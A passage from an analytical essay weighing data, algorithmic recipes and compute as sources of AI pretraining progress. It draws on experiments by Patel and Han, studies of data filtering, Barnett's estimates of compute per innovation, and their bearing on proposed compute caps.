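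Millidge proposed testing this directly by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data with the same compute. Millidge expected the datasets to matter far more than the recipes, but thought algorithms had begun to contribute more again through reinforcement learning, new attention designs and the Muon optimizer.

### Seven recipes on seven datasets

Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the optimizer, position encoding, normalization and initialization. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier selected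 from the web.

Patel and Han trained models with five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best split between model size and amount of text for each combination. All the models used the same tokenizer, batch size and passage length. They tuned the learning rate on a few small models and extrapolated, except for OLMo 2, whose developers had published suitable values. They scored the results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

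They then calculated compute-equivalent gains by matching scores instead of losses. These are the gains from 2019 to 2025 at 10¹⁹ FLOP:

| Change | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| New recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | about 44 | 1.9 |

Patel and Han summarize this as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models (12.0 divided by 3.7). Measured in doublings, the gap is smaller, with 3.6 for data and 1.9 for models. The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below Ho and colleagues' threefold rate. Patel and Han expect a lower rate because their models were small and they left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and new sources of text.

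At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets. Changing one thing at a time from the 2019 system would have required only 13 models (the starting point, six newer recipes and six newer datasets), but it would not have shown whether a recipe's effect depends on the dataset. For example, a new filter might help only a modern recipe, or a new optimizer might matter only with poor text.

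### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains are mostly independent. Their formula, which adds one number for the recipe and another for the dataset, explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. But if the gains were independent multipliers of compute, the joint gain would be about 44x instead of 15x.

A high percentage of explained variance is weak evidence against an interaction. If both separate gains start from the 2019 system, the four corners of the grid have gains of 1, 3.7, 12 and 15. An additive formula fitted to their logarithms explains 94% of the variance, even though the joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains. The formula fits well because the interaction is small compared with the dataset's large average effect, not because it is small in itself.

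On the same assumption, the new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain with the 2019 data but only about 1.25-fold with the 2025 data. The new data give a 12-fold gain with the old recipe and about 4-fold with the new one. Measured in logs, data account for 92% of the joint gain if counted first, 52% if counted last and 72% on average. Better data therefore contributed more than better recipes in either order, though only slightly when data are counted last.

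The verdict on independence also depends on the scale, because the 88% refers to test scores and the gains refer to compute. In this invented example, the new recipe adds 3 points, the new data add 6, and together they add exactly 9. The last two columns give the compute that the old system would need to reach each score, under two assumptions about how its score rises with compute:

| System | Score | Every 3 points take three times the compute | Scores rise faster above 36 |
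|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| Old recipe, new data | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| New recipe, new data | 39 | 27 | 15 |

Measured in benchmark points, the two improvements don't interact, so their joint gain is the sum of their separate gains. Measured as equivalent compute, they also don't interact if the score rises by the same number of points each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Gains of 3× and 9× then combine to 27×. If the score rises faster as compute grows, the joint gain falls well short of that product. Such a steepening curve is quite plausible, because small models often score near the level of guessing, where more compute has little visible effect at first.

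Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, so the unexplained 12% includes both any interaction and random differences between runs. *DataDecide* (2025), which also used OLMES to rank datasets, reports three runs with different random seeds for even its largest models, to separate real differences from luck. The additive formula also has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were pure noise.

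But noise of the size Patel and Han report can't explain the missing factor of three. They used at least three seeds for the curves behind their gains. One standard deviation either side of the joint rate gives a total of 11 to 20, while multiplying the low ends of the two separate estimates gives 26. They do warn that the true uncertainty for recipes is larger than their error bars, because they tuned few settings. They also had to extrapolate the gains for the GPT-NeoX recipe and the Pile dataset, but both come from the middle of the period, so they don't affect a comparison between 2019 and 2025.

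The two gains may also apply at different budgets. The new recipe's gain of 3.7 is measured against the old recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But once new data have cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, the recipe's further saving applies to a budget of about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If modern recipes help less at small budgets, the joint gain will be below 44, the product of the two gains, even if recipe and data don't interact at any given budget. Repeated runs of the four corner systems at several budgets could distinguish this from a true overlap between recipe and data.

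### Does filtering matter less for large models?

Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They suggest that it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing unstable training and easing limits on memory and speed, and that these benefits barely show up in a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also suspect that clean data helped their small models more than it would help large ones, because small models have little capacity to waste on junk and large ones may have some to spare.

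Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured the average loss on three separate collections of fairly clean text, which should, if anything, have favored the filtered versions.

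Models with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking those trained on four of the five filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the unfiltered text beat those trained on any of the five after enough training. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "France" and "Paris" are connected.

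Mohri and colleagues illustrate the role of capacity with a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart. If the model has capacity (rank) r, its lowest possible error above the noise is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

Here the σ's are the strengths of the ρ patterns to be learned, from strongest to weakest. With squared strengths of 5, 3 and 1, a model of rank 2 has an error of 1, and a model of rank 3 has none. If the two strongest patterns come from junk, the smaller model learns the junk and misses the useful pattern, while the larger one learns all three. Filtering out the junk therefore helps only the smaller model.

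These experiments concern a developer who has run out of text. A strict filter leaves so little that the model must train on it many times, and eventually the model would learn more from the discarded pages than from another repetition. The larger the original collection, the more compute it takes to reach that point. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would overtake training on the 13% kept by the RefinedWeb filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is some 2,000 times their estimate for frontier pretraining, and they extrapolated it from collections of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is the bottleneck. *TBDFiltering* (2026) supports this: Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens did significantly better on eight tests when the text was filtered than when it was sampled at random.

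So the benefit of filtering probably shrinks with compute but is unlikely to have vanished at today's budgets. The benefit of having more text grows with compute. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was large enough for Patel and Han's experiment. Above about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a developer would have to repeat text from OpenWebText, and the advantage of a larger modern dataset would grow. The 12-fold gain could therefore be too high or too low for large models.

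DataComp-LM (2024) compared datasets in larger runs, using models with up to 7 billion parameters, and claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for DCLM-Baseline. But Gundlach and colleagues read its results as showing that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at 10²⁰–10²² FLOP. This is compatible with Patel and Han's 12-fold gain if most of the improvement came from the recent switch to trained classifiers. It fits less well with steady gains from data every year.

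Small experiments can also rank datasets wrongly. The research institute Ai2 found that results on two of ten multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC Easy, were highly predictable from runs using as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rankings based on the other eight tests are less certain to hold for larger models.

### The choice of test and starting year

OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favors some datasets over others. In Patel and Han's experiment, The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which may help little on these questions, though the code could help greatly on a programming test. UltraFineWeb's creators trained their classifier to pick text that improves a model's measured performance, so some of the dataset's gain may come from a close match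 between the filter and this type of test.

The choice of measure can also change which of two recipes ranks higher. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, GPT-NeoX scored worse than GPT-2 on OLMES but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages. Patel and Han think noise in the test scores may be responsible.

The starting year may matter even more than the test. The grid begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural change in the period that Ho and colleagues studied. If the separate gains multiplied, data would account for 66% of the improvement since 2019 on a logarithmic scale. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer gave a 20–50-fold gain at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including that gain would lower data's share to 32–37%, not counting any improvements in data before 2019. The grid also ends with a recipe for dense models, so it omits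 algorithmic gains from mixture-of-experts designs. Millidge's claim covers roughly the three years before 2025, and the experiment best supports it for periods like that, when the basic architecture stayed the same.

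## How far would algorithms have come if compute had stood still?

Suppose that from 2017 onward nobody could train a model with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of what the smaller of the two original Transformers used. How much less would algorithms have improved by 2025? This question has a definite answer, unlike a question about shares of credit. Compute growth made the period's inventions more valuable, and it may also have helped researchers find them and developers adopt them. Scaling curves give a rough estimate of the lost value. Estimating how many inventions would have been missing is harder, because it means guessing what researchers would have done without more compute.

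### The same inventions on a fixed budget

Forethought used an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much algorithmic progress would have been lost if compute had not grown. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if it had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. On a logarithmic scale, the 155-fold gain is about half of the total. The other factor of 138 came from running the same inventions with more compute.

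Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so the 13-month doubling time doesn't reflect steady progress. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture-of-experts models and newer Transformer parts multiply to only 2.6. If those were the only gains over the eight years, efficiency would have doubled about every six years. That figure leaves out better data. Patel and Han included better data in their experiments with recipes and datasets, and at a constant 10¹⁹ FLOP they measured a gain of about 15-fold between 2019 and 2025, or a doubling every 18 months.

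The later version of Gundlach and colleagues' study roughly halves the total for 2012–2023, so Forethought's figures would probably change too. It also estimates that algorithms improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The earlier version gives that figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP, which conflicts with Forethought's 155. The fitted curves support the later version. If we include a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, the curves imply a gain of about 30-fold for a Transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 180-fold for one trained with 10¹⁸.

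For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain over ten years. A developer who trained only very small models may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

### How much compute did the discoveries take?

The frozen-compute figures assume that researchers would have made all the same discoveries. They might not have, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments to test their ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes.

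Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such experiments took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Barnett's estimates give these totals:

| Limit on compute for the original experiments | Innovations within the limit |
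|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 |

The nine innovations in the first row took negligible computation to develop. Most of them reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors needed only short tests, though often on many chips.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips per developer, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

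The total experimental compute per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine that used negligible compute. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain most of the increase. But researchers may have run larger experiments because they had the chips, not because the discoveries required that scale.

The Transformer, the most valuable invention on the list, was among those that took the least compute to develop. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. AdamW took less than half as much. Sanderson and colleagues, who argue that the largest advances depend on compute, agree that researchers may often find such advances in small experiments. Mixture-of-experts designs were also useful in fairly small models before developers applied them to very large ones.

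The Chinchilla study is the main counterexample. Its experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer's, so DeepMind could not have run it in that form under any of the tighter limits. But if compute had been frozen, little would have been lost without the study, because the old and new rules for dividing a compute budget give similar results until budgets become large.

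DeepSeek may have had fewer chips than its American rivals, but it still had enough for very large experiments. Of the five DeepSeek innovations on Barnett's list, four took between 9 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to develop, among the highest totals on the list. This makes DeepSeek a less clear example of how a shortage of chips can encourage better algorithms, though it is commonly used as one.

Barnett's totals may understate or overstate what discovery requires. They exclude failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper and most later tests at larger scale. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner, and they might have looked for different inventions that suited small models. So even the 155-fold gain is not a strict upper limit on what researchers could have achieved with frozen compute.

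Forethought suggests that more compute also helps discovery by making an algorithm's advantage easier to notice, if that advantage grows with compute. At today's budgets, even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, but a 20% improvement can easily go unnoticed if the baseline is better tuned.

This argument applies better to unknown inventions than to the Transformer, which already had about a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Researchers would probably have noticed a gain of that size without any growth in compute. They would have been more likely to miss inventions with little or no benefit in small models, and nobody knows how many exist.

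### Finding an invention and having a use for it

Multi-query attention shows that an invention may not be much use until models are larger. When a Transformer writes text, it repeatedly reloads stored information about earlier tokens. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Noam Shazeer proposed sharing much of that information among the parts of the attention mechanism, so the chip has less to load. Sanderson and colleagues report that this barely changed the training time per token (13.0 microseconds instead of 13.2) and made the model's predictions slightly worse, but cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

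According to Josephson, the benefits of multi-query attention were not obvious at first because researchers mainly tested it on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. As models grew, developers adopted it in systems such as PaLM and Falcon. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) described loading weights and stored information as a severe bottleneck, and showed how to convert an existing model to multi-query attention with 5% of its original training compute.

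This is good evidence that adoption can depend on compute, but weaker evidence that discovery does, because Shazeer had already found the method and its twelvefold speedup in 2019. Also, the benefit comes when people use the model, so the method gets almost no credit at any scale when progress is measured by training efficiency.

Other inventions made the growth in compute possible. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations are techniques for spreading training over many chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of a network on different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer among chips. ZeRO divides the optimizer's state among the chips so that none has to store a full copy. Without techniques like these, developers could not have trained models too large for one chip's memory.

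Like FlashAttention, all nine techniques leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so studies of AI progress count their benefit as growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare some algorithmic improvements to new vehicles and new roads rather than better fuel efficiency. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, most of these techniques would have gone unused.

### What would more compute have achieved with 2012 methods?

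We can also ask the reverse question and freeze algorithms while compute grows. The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested is a generic design that was available in 2012. Their fitted curves give these reducible losses:

| Training compute | LSTM | Modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.31 | 0.76 |

With the LSTM, more compute alone would have produced 79% of the total fall in loss above the floor, from 3.36 to 0.76. When the floor of 1.9 is included, the LSTM's starting loss is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 190 tokens. More compute reduces that number to 25, compared with 14 for the Transformer.

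The Transformer alone would have produced 22% of the fall in loss, so the two separate effects add up to almost exactly 100%. That total is a coincidence of the endpoints used here. At the larger compute budget, the Transformer removes a larger fraction of the reducible loss (42% instead of 17%), but there is less loss left to remove, and these two differences nearly cancel.

The figure for the large LSTM is an extrapolation from tiny models, and training such a model might have taken impractically long. The figure also assumes that developers would have bought just as much compute for the LSTM.

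That assumption is doubtful. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that leading AI companies' investment in compute tripled every year on average over about 15 years. Sastry and colleagues say companies spend this way because more compute has reliably produced more capable systems. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that efficiency gains usually make companies spend more on training, because a more intelligent system is so valuable. If that is right, companies with worse algorithms would have had less reason to spend.

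If spending had stayed flat for the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, chips improving 1.3-fold a year would have raised compute about 18-fold, compared with 1.3 million-fold in the table. The LSTM's reducible loss would then have fallen from 3.36 to 2.77, which is 23% of the total fall. The contribution of compute with old methods is therefore 79% if spending was independent of algorithms and 23% if all the growth in spending depended on them. The true share is probably between these figures, but none of these sources measures how much spending depended on better algorithms.

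### Shares when each cause promotes the other

Suppose that effective compute grew by ten powers of ten, six from compute and four from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are 60% and 40%, with no interaction to divide. Now suppose that two of the four powers from algorithms would not have existed without growing compute, and that developers would not have bought three of the six powers of compute without better algorithms. The following table compares the two ways of counting:

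| What stays at its old level | Loss if the other factor keeps its actual path | Loss if the other factor responds |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 of 10 powers | 8 of 10 powers |
| Algorithms | 4 of 10 powers | 7 of 10 powers |

The figures in the last column add up to 150% of the growth. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the overlap, which comes from the history that produced the two factors rather than from the formula that combines them.

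A Shapley calculation on a fitted scaling law treats compute and algorithms as independent inputs. It is useful for estimating how a 2025 algorithm would perform with a 2017 compute budget. But the fitted law can't show how algorithms would respond if compute were held down for a decade, which anyone considering such a policy would need to know.

Asymmetric Shapley values can account for a causal order, but compute and algorithms influence each other in turn. An analyst could split the history into dated steps so that each step has a causal order. For instance, the Transformer may have encouraged the spending that later paid for the Chinchilla study. The analyst would need separate evidence for every link.

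### What would a limit on training compute do?

The draft agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Forethought discusses is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would also require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and would ban clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Barnett is also one of the four authors.

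Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research as well as chips, partly because the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink to less than one chip within three years to give the same protection. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them.

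If Forethought is right that this rate depends on growing compute, it would not hold under a cap. The table compares it with the gains at fixed compute described above:

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Forethought's estimate at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
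| Patel and Han's experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Mixture of experts and newer Transformer parts only | 1.13-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The slower rates suggest that a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP could last considerably longer than the threefold rate implies, but they aren't forecasts. The 1.9-fold rate depends on the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't repeat. The 1.13-fold rate is probably too low because it omits better data and post-training. All three reflect inventions made while researchers had more and more compute for experiments.

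The cap would do less to prevent discoveries. Every innovation on Barnett's list took less than 10²⁴ FLOP across all its experiments, and two-thirds took less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin. If the trend continues, though, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so the cap could become more restrictive.

Barnett finds that researchers could still have made many of the same inventions with limited compute, while Gundlach and colleagues warn that such limits may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Both can be right, because researchers could keep making discoveries that yield smaller gains when compute is fixed.

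Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs needs less support from research restrictions than Scher and colleagues believe. That weakens one of Scher and colleagues' three arguments for restricting research. The other two are that a single invention could bring several years of progress at once, and that a method outside deep learning might need far less compute. Both remain possible even if the average rate of algorithmic progress is lower.

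Forethought also considers the opposite policy. Under a proposal called *AI 2040*, governments would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. The slowdown would be hard to sustain if more compute makes valuable algorithms easier to notice. It could also make discoveries more disruptive, because an algorithm that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if researchers find it later, at a larger scale.

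The past may be a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Many earlier gains depended on growing compute budgets, which suggests that progress would be slow. But if each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, we can infer little about the number available at 10²⁷ FLOP from the number available at 10¹⁸. Forethought suggests that AI systems doing research with a fixed 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that are out of reach at 10²⁷. The dependence of past gains on scale is therefore a reason both to lower the central estimate of progress under fixed compute and to widen the range around it.
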